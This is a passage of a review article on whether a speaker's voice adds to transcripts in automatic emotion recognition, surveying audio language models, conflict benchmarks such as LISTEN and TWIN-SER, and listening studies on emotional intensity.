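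Voice alone does reasonably well on this task, so the small gain from adding it to text suggests that it mostly carries the same information as the words. Some of this overlap may occur because speech encoders also pick up the words themselves.

### Ready-made audio models

Audio language models accept a recording and a transcript in the same prompt, so it is easy to give one model both versions of the task. Jing and Laban did this with three models, using MELD and eNTERFACE'05, a set of 1,287 clips in which people speak sentences written to express one of six emotions. They tried a short prompt that only listed the possible labels and a detailed one that also described typical cues for each emotion and included instructions for cases where words and voice conflicted.

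| Model | Data | Prompt | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, text and voice | Gain from voice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-audio | eNTERFACE | Short | 84.7% | 87.3% | +2.6 |
| GPT-audio | eNTERFACE | Detailed | 81.4% | 90.7% | +9.3 |
| GPT-audio | MELD | Short | 59.7% | 58.0% | −1.7 |
| GPT-audio | MELD | Detailed | 60.6% | 54.0% | −6.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | eNTERFACE | Short | 76.7% | 70.0% | −6.7 |
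| Qwen2-Audio | eNTERFACE | Detailed | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| GLM-4-Voice | eNTERFACE | Short | 68.6% | 62.7% | −5.9 |
| GLM-4-Voice | eNTERFACE | Detailed | 72.9% | 72.0% | −0.9 |

Of the three, only GPT-audio benefits. The eNTERFACE figures come from a test set of about a tenth of the clips, so GPT-audio's gain of 2.6 points amounts to about three clips. The gain of 9.3 points is more convincing, but the detailed prompt also lowered the text-only score. Against the better text-only score of 84.7%, the gain is 6.0 points.

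GLM-4-Voice changed its answer on more than a third of the eNTERFACE clips when it received the recording, but the new answers were no more accurate than the old ones.

On MELD, even GPT-audio loses accuracy when voice is added, while Wang and Beigi's trained system gains. This is probably because a classifier trained on labelled clips can learn how much weight to give the voice, including very little, while a model that receives only a prompt gets no such feedback. This explanation would also fit the results of Wu and colleagues, whose fine-tuned model lost almost no accuracy on MELD when they added written descriptions of the voice.

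Watawana and colleagues gave several general audio models speech without a transcript. On IEMOCAP, Audio Flamingo 3 had a macro F1 of 76.7, about the same as the team's own trained system with speech and human transcripts. But IEMOCAP has been available since 2008, so a general audio model may have been trained on some of it. On MELD, the best audio model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, reached 43.3, below the 47.3 that Gemma 3 got from the human transcripts.

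### The Interspeech 2025 challenge

Most of the results so far come from actors. For spontaneous speech, the best evidence comes from a challenge at the 2025 Interspeech conference, which used clips from MSP-Podcast. Entrants had 84,260 clips for training and had to assign one of eight emotions to each of 3,200 test clips. Neutral was almost 26 times as common as fear in the training data, while the test set was balanced across the emotions. The organisers supplied no transcripts for the test clips, so systems that used text had to get it from speech recognition.

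Dutta and colleagues' system, ABHINAYA, combines five models by majority vote. On a balanced validation set, the two text models had macro F1 scores of 32.8 and 33.7, and the two speech models had 34.4 and 37.7. The speech-text model scored 35.4, lower than the better speech model. The combined system scored 41.81 on the test set and came fourth out of 166 entries in the challenge. At the deadline, the speech-text model had completed only 3 of its 20 planned passes through the training data. After they finished training it, the combined system scored 44.02, higher than any published result from the challenge.

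Some of that last improvement may be luck. The same extra training lowered the vote's score on the validation set, from 43.01 to 42.31.

The ten-point difference between a text model's 33.7 and the 44.02 reached by voting can't all be credited to voice, because voting improves accuracy even when no model has a new kind of input. For example, suppose three text classifiers choose between two emotions, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which comes to 64.8%, almost five points better than one classifier alone. Real classifiers make similar mistakes, so the gain from voting is usually smaller, but there is still some gain.

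In *MEDUSA*, the winning entry, Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2025) combined 14 models, 12 of which used both speech and text. On their internal test set, the best single model had a macro F1 of 44.0 and the combination 47.2. The best single model already used both speech and text, so the extra 3.2 points came from combining models. A simple majority vote scored 43.9, and the improvement appeared only when they trained a small extra layer to weigh the models' predictions. On the official test set, the system scored 43.16.

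ABHINAYA's own results support this. Adding the larger text model to the other four raised the vote's score from 40.99 to 42.31 on the validation set, even though a text model adds no information about the voice. Dutta and colleagues did not test a vote among five text models, which they would have needed to isolate the effect of voice.

The paper's closest to a fair comparison is between two single models that are similar in size and used the same training loss, but build on different language models. The fine-tuned text model scored 33.68 and the speech-text model scored 35.43, a gain of 1.75 points. If the comparison is roughly right, voice adds about two points on podcast speech, and most of the increase from the thirties to 44 comes from the vote.

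Other entries report how much text adds to speech but give no text-only score, so the gain from voice can't be calculated from them. Their results do show that accuracy depends strongly on how speech and text are combined. *Enhancing Speech Emotion Recognition with Graph-Based Multimodal Fusion and Prosodic Features* (Ferreira, Gris and colleagues, 2025) reports a macro F1 of 36.6 for speech alone. Adding text with four different fusion methods, using the same speech and text encoders, gave scores from 36.4 to 40.1, so the worst method brought no improvement over speech alone. In *MEDUSA*, switching from the system's own fusion method to late fusion lowered the score by an average of 2.5 points across four models, which is more than the apparent gain from voice in ABHINAYA.

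Ferreira and colleagues also added pitch measurements to their best combination. One way of encoding pitch lowered the score from 40.1 to 39.7, and another raised it to 40.7. The speech encoder had probably already captured most of the useful pitch information.

### Why the gain varies

Voice adds little when the transcript already identifies the emotion. Jing and Laban trained a simple classifier on the transcripts of each of their datasets. On eNTERFACE, it had a macro F1 of 100, because the dataset has a fixed set of sentences and each one goes with a particular emotion. Voice can't improve the score of a classifier trained this way. GPT-audio could gain 9 points from voice on the same dataset only because it hadn't been trained on those sentences. RAVDESS uses two neutral sentences, so its transcripts don't reveal the emotion. The same simple classifier scored 27 on MELD and 24 on CMU-MOSEI,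 so the words of a single line reveal much less about the emotion in those datasets than in eNTERFACE.

Voice can improve accuracy only if the recordings carry information about emotion. In *CLEAR* (2026), text features alone have a macro F1 of 65.9 on IEMOCAP, and acoustic features alone have 62.6. On MELD, the figures are 49.0 and 27.9. Removing the acoustic features from the full system lowers the score by 3.5 points on IEMOCAP and by less on MELD. This probably understates the value of the voice, because the rest of the system still receives written descriptions of the audio. In *MVFA* (2026), voice and face without text also do poorly on MELD. Their accuracy is 47.2%, about what a program would get by always answering "neutral", since about half of the lines in MELD are neutral.

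Part of MELD's weakness lies in its recordings. An automatic tool cut the clips using subtitle times, and Watawana and colleagues found many so short that Whisper transcribed nothing from them, although the human transcript had a full line. A text-only baseline then gets words that are missing from the audio, which makes voice look less useful than it would with properly cut clips. Clips can also contain words that are missing from the transcript. In one transcribed as "Yeah!", Wang and Beigi found that the speaker goes on to say that it really has been great, too. They removed badly matched clips and those in which they could not find the speaker's face. This may be why voice helped their system on MELD when it did not help GPT-audio, but they did not test their system on the unfiltered clips, so the effect of the cleaning is unknown.

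Acted speech may overstate how much voice adds. The gain from voice is 6.7 points on IEMOCAP, which is acted, and about two on podcasts, where speech is spontaneous. But MELD is also acted, and results there range from a gain of 4.4 points to a loss of 6.6. These studies also differ in their models, emotion lists and measures. A proper test would record the same people acting and talking freely, then run one system on both sets of recordings.

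Earlier lines in a conversation can supply some of what the voice would otherwise add. If a character has just heard bad news, a flat "okay" is easy to interpret without hearing it. Removing the dialogue history from the system in *CLEAR* lowers macro F1 by 5.9 points on MELD and 2.1 on IEMOCAP. With GPT-audio, however, context helped more when the model also received the voice. Jing and Laban tested it on 704 MELD utterances, chosen so that all emotions were equally common. Adding the preceding lines raised accuracy from 54.8% to 57.5% with text alone and from 52.3% to 56.5% with text and voice. Adding voice still lowered accuracy, but by 1.0 point instead of 2.5. Perhaps the preceding lines made the tone easier to interpret.

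An average gain can hide large differences between emotions. Dutta and colleagues report F1 scores for each emotion for the two models that differ by 1.75 points overall.

| Emotion | Text model | Speech-text model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger | 37.1 | 50.7 | +13.6 |
| Happiness | 43.3 | 50.9 | +7.6 |
| Contempt | 22.6 | 25.6 | +3.1 |
| Fear | 27.7 | 29.1 | +1.4 |
| Sadness | 47.5 | 46.9 | −0.6 |
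| Surprise | 33.5 | 31.8 | −1.7 |
| Neutral | 20.5 | 16.4 | −4.1 |
| Disgust | 37.3 | 32.1 | −5.2 |

Each emotion has only 326 clips in this set, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the gain for anger is too large to dismiss. With the same two models, voice would look very valuable on a test set with many angry and happy clips but could show no gain on one with mostly neutral clips.

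Whether voice appears to help also depends on the measure. With the short prompt on MELD, adding voice lowered GPT-audio's accuracy by 1.7 points but raised its macro F1 from 47.9 to 48.3.

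## What happens when the words and the voice disagree

A character in a TV clip says in an irritated voice, "You're right, the party's fantastic. Please, tell me more," and adds that hearing about it never gets old. The clip is part of LISTEN, a test that Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) present in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* The clip has two labels, excitement for the words and anger for the delivery. In the paper's example, an audio language model answered "excitement" both from the recording alone and from the recording with its transcript.

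Words and voice conflict when each on its own points to a different emotion. Sarcasm often causes this conflict, but it can also occur without sarcasm, as when a caller insists through tears that everything is fine. Sarcasm can also work without the voice, as it does in text messages. Many readers would probably recognise it in a transcript if the praise was excessive.

When a transcript is ambiguous, the voice can single out one emotion without contradicting the words. "Yeah", for example, fits many emotions. A neutral transcript, such as the RAVDESS sentence about kids talking by the door, suggests no emotion. If a model labels an angry recording of that sentence "neutral", it may have relied on the words, or it may be bad at recognising anger from sound. Mistakes on conflicting clips are more informative. A model that answers "excitement" for the line about the party has probably followed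 the words, although angry and excited voices can also sound alike.

### The LISTEN benchmark

LISTEN has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about clips from existing datasets. Chen and colleagues tested five models that accept sound: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, and Baichuan-Omni-1.5. They also tested a text-only Qwen3 model for comparison. The table gives the percent accuracy of two of the models.

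| Clips | Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, sound | Gemini 2.5 Pro, sound and text | Qwen2.5-Omni, sound | Qwen2.5-Omni, sound and text | Always choosing the most common label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 3,428 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 34.0 | 19.8 | 16.9 |
| Matching words and voice | 3,155 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 36.6 | 38.6 | 26.5 |
| Conflicting words and voice | 381 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 38.5 | 39.1 | 39.0 |
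| No words, such as laughs and sighs | 975 | 15.7 | n/a | 22.7 | n/a | 32.6 |

The best evidence that models rely on words comes from the neutral sentences. Adding the transcript lowered the accuracy of four of the five models, although the recordings stayed the same. From sound alone, Qwen2.5-Omni labelled 38% of the angry clips as anger and 48% as neutral. With the transcript added, it labelled 11% as anger and 76% as neutral. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, and its accuracy on the angry clips rose from 40% to 54%.

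Reliance on words can't explain every "neutral" answer, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro also tended to answer "neutral" for laughs and sighs, which contain no words. "Neutral" may be its default when it can't identify the emotion. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) reports that audio models detected pain in the voice no better than chance when the sentence was neutral, but were almost always right when the speaker put the pain into words. Most answered "no pain" for nearly every neutral sentence, while OpenAI's gpt-realtime answered "pain" for 85% of the pain-free recordings. Its answers depended on the sound but were usually wrong.

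On the conflicting clips, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the most common label by less than four points, and none of the other models clearly beat it. Chen and colleagues also calculated how often each model would be right by chance, given how often it chose each answer:

expected accuracy = Σ pᵢqᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the model's answers that name emotion i and qᵢ is the share of clips with that label. For example, a model that answers "ridicule" 70% of the time, on clips of which 40% have that label, would get 28% right from this habit alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro's expected accuracy was 23.3%, so its 42.6% does reflect some use of the clips.

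Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly labelled these clips as happiness, neutral, surprise or sadness when given only the text, but often as ridicule or frustration when given the sound. Chen and colleagues conclude that models detect the conflict but can't identify the emotion behind it. That seems plausible, and it means the models do more than transcribe. But the questions changed along with the input. Some text-only questions were about literal meaning, while one question used with sound was about the speaker's "true emotional state", a phrase that may itself hint at sarcasm.

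The labels changed too, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure how much voice improves accuracy. For the party line, the correct answer is "excitement" when the model has only text and "anger" when it has sound.

In *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025) tested four models on synthetic speech whose words expressed one emotion and whose voice expressed another. The models' answers mostly matched the emotion in the words.

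### Live voice systems

In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested what voice systems do in a conflict, as well as which emotion they name. They used four systems: GPT Realtime 2 from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live from Google, and two versions of Qwen3.5 Omni from Alibaba, called Plus and Flash. Each system played the agent on three kinds of phone call, with synthetic speech for the caller:

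- A 911 dispatcher calls back someone who says the call was an accident and everything is fine. The caller is either calm or crying.
- A bank officer checks a transfer of $8,400, which the customer authorises in a calm or frightened voice.
- A recruiter asks someone to volunteer at a food drive. The person agrees either sincerely or sarcastically.

Bartelds and colleagues ran each version five times on each system, for 120 calls in all. The systems did what the words called for in 119 of them. All four ended every call with the crying person and enrolled every sarcastic volunteer. The exception was a call in which GPT Realtime 2 did not approve a frightened customer's transfer.

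Three of the systems usually answered correctly when asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus answered yes in all 20 runs for each emotional recording and in none for the calm or sincere ones. Qwen3.5 Omni Flash was not reliable. It called both the frightened customer and the calm one frightened in all 20 runs, and it called the sincere volunteer sarcastic more often than the sarcastic one. So a failure to detect the emotion does not explain the other three systems' decisions.

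Bartelds and colleagues then told the systems not to act on the words alone if the voice suggested a problem. This helped on the bank call, where Gemini escalated the frightened customer's transfer in all five runs, GPT Realtime 2 and Omni Plus in four, and Omni Flash in two. It made little difference on the emergency call, where only one run, by Omni Plus, kept the crying caller on the line.

The results are striking, but the study is small. The direct questions used only six recordings, and each set of 20 runs repeated the same clip. The dispatcher's instructions also described the call as a short, routine callback, which may have encouraged the systems to hang up. Five human listeners identified the emotion in every emotional clip, but Bartelds and colleagues did not ask people to make the same decisions as the systems, and some human recruiters might also sign up a sarcastic volunteer.

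### The TWIN-SER benchmark

*Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes TWIN-SER, a set of 378 synthetic clips made so that the speaker's emotion differs from what the words suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a line and a scenario for each clip, and speech software produced the audio, about 61% of it in Chinese and the rest in English. Twelve experts discarded clips whose voice did not clearly convey the intended emotion. In one clip, a soldier recording a last message tells his parents he loves them in a voice full of fear.

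The collection's definition of conflict is broader than the one above. In 109 of the clips the words are neutral, as when someone announces in a frightened voice that the emergency exit is blocked. Those clips test whether a classifier can use the voice at all, without requiring it to choose between two emotions.

Peng and colleagues point to large falls in accuracy. A classifier built on the speech encoder HuBERT was right on 80.1% of clips from ESD, a dataset of acted speech, but only 32.9% of clips from TWIN-SER. However, they had trained it on other clips from ESD, so any unfamiliar dataset would probably have lowered its score. Emo-Emilia is a fairer comparison because it was also new to the classifier but has no deliberate conflicts between words and voice.

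| Classifier | Accuracy on Emo-Emilia | Accuracy on TWIN-SER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HuBERT encoder | 34.4% | 32.9% |
| Whisper encoder | 50.5% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 70.6% | 34.7% |
| DAS, Peng and colleagues' own system | 51.1% | 59.4% |

HuBERT and Whisper are almost as inaccurate when the words and the voice don't conflict, so most of HuBERT's drop in accuracy seems to come from the change of dataset. Qwen2.5-Omni loses about half its accuracy when they do conflict, which is much better evidence that conflict reduces accuracy.

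DAS extracts words and vocal detail with separate encoders and combines them with attention. Its lead over the Whisper classifier is large, but Peng and colleagues chose some of its settings because they worked best on TWIN-SER. With other settings it scored between 55% and 59%, so its true advantage is probably a little smaller. Peng and colleagues also break down errors by emotion for DAS and five other classifiers, and none of the six identified any of the 61 clips labelled fear or disgust.

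*When Tone and Words Disagree* (Huang, Lv and colleagues, January 2026) is an earlier version of this work. It has the same number of clips and the same main scores under different names, so the two papers are one piece of evidence.

### Why models underuse the voice

In an audio language model, a speech encoder passes its vectors to a language model, which produces the answer. Researchers have proposed two explanations for why these models make little use of the voice. Huang and colleagues argue that the encoder loses vocal detail because its design favours the meaning of the words. The other explanation is that the detail reaches the language model but has little effect on the answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that this happens because most audio language models started as text-only models and may have kept a preference for words.

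The TWIN-SER results don't fit the first explanation well. Whisper's encoder, which was trained to transcribe speech, did better than every other existing encoder on those clips.

Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested both explanations in *Represented but Ignored*. They used recordings in which the same or nearly the same words are spoken with different emotions, or as a question and a statement, so a model can't get the answer from the words alone. They first used probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal vectors. If a probe can identify the emotion, the vectors must contain information about it.

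For Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, probes recovered the emotion from the audio vectors entering the language model with 69% to 92% accuracy, 28 to 35 points better than with an untrained encoder. In Phi-4-multimodal, by contrast, the middle of the encoder held clear information about emotion on CREMA-D, but much of it was lost before the vectors reached the language model. On VESUS, another emotion dataset, probes of Phi-4 did poorly at every layer. Phi-4 did preserve the difference between questions and statements.

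Peng and Nuchged then checked whether the correct category was readable inside the language model, and how much the recording changed its answers. They compared three inputs: the transcript, the recording, and the transcript with a written note on how the speaker sounded. The measure is

share used = (recording − transcript) / (transcript with note − transcript)

where each term is the model's recall. If recall is 0.3 with the transcript, 0.5 with the recording and 0.7 with the note, the model has used half of the available improvement.

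| Model | Question or statement | Emotion, CREMA-D | Emotion, VESUS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36% | 48% | 24% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31% | 23% | 16% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | Excluded, as it trained on this dataset | 59% |

The researchers conclude that in seven of the 11 cases, the information was present in the language model but underused. In the most extreme case, DeSTA2.5-Audio's internal vectors separated questions from statements perfectly, but the model answered "statement" every time.

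The evidence for emotion is more mixed than that total suggests. Four of the seven cases are about questions and statements, so only three are about emotion, out of seven emotion results overall. Of the other four emotion results, Phi-4's two trace back to its encoder, and Audio Flamingo 3 used nearly all the information on CREMA-D. In the last, Qwen2.5-Omni on VESUS, information about the emotion reached the language model but was hard to read from its later layers.

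Peng and Nuchged also changed the internal vectors directly. Pushing Qwen2.5-Omni's vectors towards anger raised the model's recall for angry CREMA-D clips from 0.37 to 1.00, which shows that the vectors can affect the answer. But a push that strong also made the model label some neutral clips as angry, so it doesn't fix the problem.

None of these recordings paired emotional words with a conflicting emotional voice, so applying the results to conflicts requires extrapolation. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) tested conflicts directly, with 3,594 items and six models. Two techniques for strengthening the audio signal did not make the models' answers follow the voice. One of them also failed on the task other researchers had designed it for, so its failure on conflicts provides little evidence about the cause.

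### Measuring conflict in ordinary recordings

LISTEN and TWIN-SER use clips that researchers picked or made to have conflicting words and voice. Jing and Laban instead measured how far words and voice diverge in three existing datasets, then checked whether models make more errors when the gap is larger.

They placed both in a space with three dimensions: valence, activation and dominance. For the words, they looked up each one in a dictionary of human ratings and averaged the results. For the voice, they used a speech model trained to predict the same three values from podcast clips. They put both sets of values on a scale from −1 to 1 and measured the straight-line distance:

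d = √((V_text − V_voice)² + (A_text − A_voice)² + (D_text − D_voice)²)

If the words of the party line scored (0.8, 0.4, 0.3) and the voice scored (−0.4, 0.5, 0.4), the distance between them would be √(1.44 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.21. Nearly all of that distance would come from the difference in valence.

To turn distances into scores, Jing and Laban fitted two overlapping bell curves to the distances in the training data, one for small gaps and one for large gaps. The conflict score is the probability that a clip belongs to the large-gap group:

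score = π₂N₂(d) / (π₁N₁(d) + π₂N₂(d))

Here N₁ and N₂ are the heights of the small-gap and large-gap curves at distance d, and π₁ and π₂ are the sizes of the two groups. If the weighted heights are 0.1 and 0.4, the score is 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8. Clips scoring 0.5 or more count as conflicting.

Two people judged whether words and voice matched in 180 of the acted eNTERFACE'05 clips. The score had a rank correlation of 0.65 with their judgements. The raters called 15% to 17% of the low-scoring clips conflicting, compared with 85% to 92% of the rest. They agreed with each other only moderately (0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so their judgements are an uncertain standard for testing the score.

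The score also picks up differences other than conflict between emotions. "Everything was so perfect! I just don't understand!" scores 0.81, although both its words and its voice are closest to sadness. Neutral words in a furious voice could also score highly, because the two differ in activation. Averaging word ratings also ignores grammar, so "not happy" gets much of its value from "happy".

The main results are for GPT-audio. An odds ratio above 1 means that errors are more likely when the conflict score is one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for the labelled emotion, clip length and several other factors.

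| Dataset | Correlation with raters | Odds ratio, text and voice | Odds ratio, text only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eNTERFACE'05, acted sentences | 0.65 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| MELD, acted dialogue | 0.58 | 1.15 | 1.11, not statistically significant |
| CMU-MOSEI, spontaneous monologues | 0.62 | 1.20 | 1.22 |

These effects are modest. On MELD, GPT-audio is wrong about 42% of the time when given the text, the voice and the short prompt. An odds ratio of 1.15 would raise its error rate to about 45%.

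Jing and Laban argue that the extra errors come from combining two channels that disagree, since the score predicts errors in all three datasets when the model has the voice. Only eNTERFACE clearly supports this, because on the other two datasets the effect with voice was not significantly different from the effect without it. GPT-audio also gave no usable label for about 15% of the CMU-MOSEI clips, and the effect there nearly vanished when Jing and Laban counted these clips as errors. They found no effect on CMU-MOSEI with the Qwen or GLM models.

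A text-only model has no access to the voice, so its errors cannot come from difficulty combining the voice with the words. If the score still predicts those errors, the words may be unusual or hard to interpret. Annotators may also have based their labels on the voice when it contradicted the words, in which case a text-only model would get those labels wrong however well it interpreted the transcript.

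In 23.9% of the high-conflict lines in MELD, the voice matched the labelled emotion but the words suggested a different one, compared with about 3% in eNTERFACE. A model that could identify when the voice is more reliable than the words could therefore gain a lot from using it in dialogue. MELD may contain more of these cases, because Jing and Laban had to leave out about a fifth of its lines, mostly very short ones with no words in the dictionary.

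Supervised classifiers showed the opposite pattern, doing better on high-conflict clips. Jing and Laban trained three on eNTERFACE, using only the three values for the words and the three for the voice, and accuracy ranged from 85% to 96%. The classifiers could learn from labelled examples what a particular mismatch means, whereas GPT-audio had only a prompt. If angry clips often combine mild words with a tense voice, for instance, a classifier can learn to treat that mismatch as a sign of anger.

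But eNTERFACE is also unusually easy for a trained classifier because each sentence goes with one emotion, so unusual word values can identify the sentence and therefore the label. A classifier that used only the word values also made fewer errors as the conflict score rose, with an odds ratio of 0.80, compared with 0.82 when it had the voice values too. The words-only classifier had no information about the voice, so its advantage on high-conflict clips can't come from interpreting the mismatch.

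Jing and Laban also show that the choice of text-only model can mislead researchers about the effect of adding the voice. They gave the same eNTERFACE transcripts to GPT-audio and gpt-5.2, which were almost equally accurate. For GPT-audio, a higher conflict score went with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.97). For gpt-5.2, conflict had no clear effect (odds ratio 1.12, 95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.37). When GPT-audio received both text and voice, its odds ratio was 1.25. Researchers who compared this with gpt-5.2's text-only result would conclude that adding the voice hardly matters, but with GPT-audio in both conditions, the effect of conflict changes direction.

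## Whether voice helps most with intense emotions

It seems natural that voice should matter most when a speaker feels something strongly. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Intense emotions change the voice more than mild ones do.
2. Transcripts often miss that change.
3. The change helps to identify the emotion.

The argument depends on the last premise because a classifier is scored on whether it names the right emotion. A voice can make it obvious that someone is upset without showing whether they are furious or terrified.

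There is good evidence that the voice changes as emotion becomes more intense. Transcripts miss much of that change, although strong feeling also tends to change the words. The argument that voice helps most with intense emotions is weakest where it infers a particular emotion from a changed voice, because the most extreme voices are harder to interpret than moderately intense ones. No study appears to have published text-only and text-and-voice scores split by rated intensity, so the claim remains untested.

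### How much the voice changes

*Emotion Intensity and its Control for Emotional Voice Conversion* (2022) notes that emotional intensity affects speaking rate and pitch as well as loudness, and that these features can differ more between a mild and a strong version of one emotion than between two different emotions.

Listeners hear differences in intensity well. In *The paradoxical role of emotional intensity in the perception of vocal affect*, Holz, Larrouy-Maestri and Poeppel (2021) recorded ten women making wordless sounds, such as screams, laughs and moans, to express six states (anger, fear, pain, triumph, pleasant surprise and sexual pleasure) at four levels of intensity. Thirty people judged 480 of these sounds. Their average intensity rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose from 3.1 for the mildest level to 5.5 for the most extreme. It rose almost as much when listeners named the wrong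 emotion.

This should help a system judge how strong an emotion is. It may make naming the emotion harder, because a classifier that has learned what strong anger sounds like can miss mild anger, as Nasr and colleagues' classifier missed quiet anger.

### How much the transcript misses

*PAIR* (2026) describes a conversational agent that transcribes users' speech before estimating their emotions, so it never uses their tone. Its estimates of activation correlated at only 0.24 with the users' own ratings. Eight participants said the agent misjudged intensity. One said it took her emotions as "way too extreme", and another distinguished venting from actually being angry. Using the voice might not have fixed these errors, since people can sound calmer than they feel.

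Text-only classifiers also have trouble telling excited speakers from happy ones. *Causal Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (2026) suggests this is because transcripts lack the acoustic signs of intensity. It lists other signs that a transcript can keep, including words such as "so" and "really", exclamation marks and repetition.

*The Mirror to Our Soul?* (Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger, 2017) provides the best evidence on whether words become more revealing as emotions get stronger. The researchers collected 1,877 recorded sentences from 23 datasets, some posed by actors and some spontaneous. Three speech experts and three students rated, from 0 to 4, how emotional each speaker sounded and how much the words revealed about the emotion. The researchers then drew about 20 posed and 20 spontaneous clips at each of three intensity levels. The table gives the average rating for how much the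 words revealed.

| Clips | Low intensity | Medium intensity | High intensity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spontaneous | 0.65 | 1.29 | 1.52 |
| Posed | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

In the spontaneous clips, the words revealed more than twice as much about the emotion at high intensity as at low intensity. A text-only baseline should therefore also improve as emotions get stronger, so the gain from adding voice could stay the same or shrink. The posed clips showed no such rise, probably because actors often read sentences that researchers chose for their neutral wording.

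Even 1.52 is a low rating on this scale, so the words still left out much of the emotion. The raters heard the voice while judging the words, and a furious delivery may have made ordinary words seem more revealing.

### Whether stronger emotions are easier to name

In another experiment, Juslin and colleagues played the 60 spontaneous clips to 17 students, who chose among eight emotion categories and "other emotion". On average, 72% of listeners chose the most common category for a high-intensity clip, compared with 58% for medium intensity and 46% for low intensity.

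Juslin and colleagues compare the 72% with a chance level of 11%, or one in nine, which makes the result look stronger than it is. If 17 people guessed at random among nine options, the most popular option would get about four votes, or roughly 24%. But the same correction applies at every intensity, so it doesn't explain the rise from 46% to 72%.

The cause of the rise is less clear. Many of the spontaneous clips had no known correct emotion, so the percentages measure agreement among listeners, which could be high even if they all misread the speaker. The mix of emotions also changed with intensity. Anger and sadness made up 69% of the answers for high-intensity clips but only 21% for low-intensity ones, where contentment and boredom were most common. Anger may simply be easier to recognise than contentment. The listeners could also hear the words, which revealed more in the intense clips,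 although the listeners understood little French or German, two of the languages used.

In *Interpreting the Intensity of Vocal Emotions Across Cultures* (Liang, van Hout and van Heuven, 2026), eight Dutch and eight Korean actors expressed eight emotions using the same meaningless sentence, so the words gave no clue to the emotion. The sentence suited the sounds of both languages. Thirty-one Dutch and 24 Korean listeners heard 128 recordings in each language, chose an emotion for each and rated its intensity from 1 to 4.

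Both groups gave higher intensity ratings when they had identified the emotion correctly. Dutch listeners, for instance, rated Dutch recordings of tenderness 1.67 on average overall, and 2.22 when they recognised the emotion. Stronger expression may have made the emotion easier to recognise, or listeners may have rated the emotion as stronger when they were sure what they were hearing.

Other listening tests mostly had similar results. In *MES-P* (2018), a set of acted Mandarin speech, seven raters recognised intense anger 93% of the time and moderate sadness 75% of the time, though those clips differ in emotion as well as intensity. Liang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that varied intensity in steps of 10%. Recognition of anger rose steadily with intensity, while recognition of happiness rose only at high intensities.

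### The fall at peak intensity

Most such studies test emotions only up to a strong intensity. Holz and colleagues also included a "peak" level for the most extreme states, and the pattern reverses at that level. The activation ratings in the table come from a separate group of 30 listeners.

| Measure | Low | Moderate | Strong | Peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named the intended emotion | 49% | 54% | 58% | 43% |
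| Chose an emotion of the right valence | 73% | 74% | 76% | 68% |
| Average intensity rating (1 to 7) | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Average activation rating (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 5.8 |

Recognition improves from low to moderate intensity, but the difference between moderate and strong intensity isn't statistically significant. At peak intensity, recognition is worse than it is for the mildest sounds. Listeners could tell that the emotion was extreme, but often not which emotion it was. When the emotion was positive and at its peak, they chose a positive emotion only 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

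Another 30 listeners rated how clearly they heard each of the six emotions in every sound, instead of choosing one. Their accuracy also rose and then fell, from 58% to 62%, 65% and finally 51%. Forcing people to pick a single label is therefore unlikely to have caused the fall.

Holz and colleagues suggest that extreme sounds work mainly as an alarm. A scream gets attention first, and the listener then works out its meaning, partly from the situation. They also describe an earlier study in which the vocal reactions of real lottery winners sounded more negative to listeners when the prize was larger.

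Recognition did not fall for every emotion. It improved for triumph at the peak and was about the same for fear at every level. The sounds were also posed, wordless and no longer than two seconds, unlike ordinary conversation. Few phone calls or podcasts contain emotion this extreme, so the fall at the peak may never matter for a classifier used on them.

Words are more useful when the tone of voice is ambiguous. A shriek alone could mean terror or delight, but a shriek of "We won!" is easy to interpret. Voice might therefore help most with strong emotions and less with the most extreme ones, at least when the task is to name the emotion. If the task is to predict activation, voice should remain useful even for the most extreme emotions.

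### Why voice can reveal activation but confuse anger with joy

Strong feeling affects breathing, the vibration of the vocal folds and the movements that form speech. Many of these effects depend on how worked up the speaker is, whatever the cause. *Towards Interpretable Emotion Recognition* (Kaloga and Kodrasi, 2025) cites studies that link a higher average pitch to anger, fear and excitement, and a lower one to boredom. Pitch can therefore separate an excited speaker from a bored one, but is less useful for telling delight from rage. *Heterogeneous bimodal attention fusion for speech emotion recognition* (2025) makes the same point about anger and joy, which can both be loud and high-pitched although one is a negative emotion and the other a positive one.

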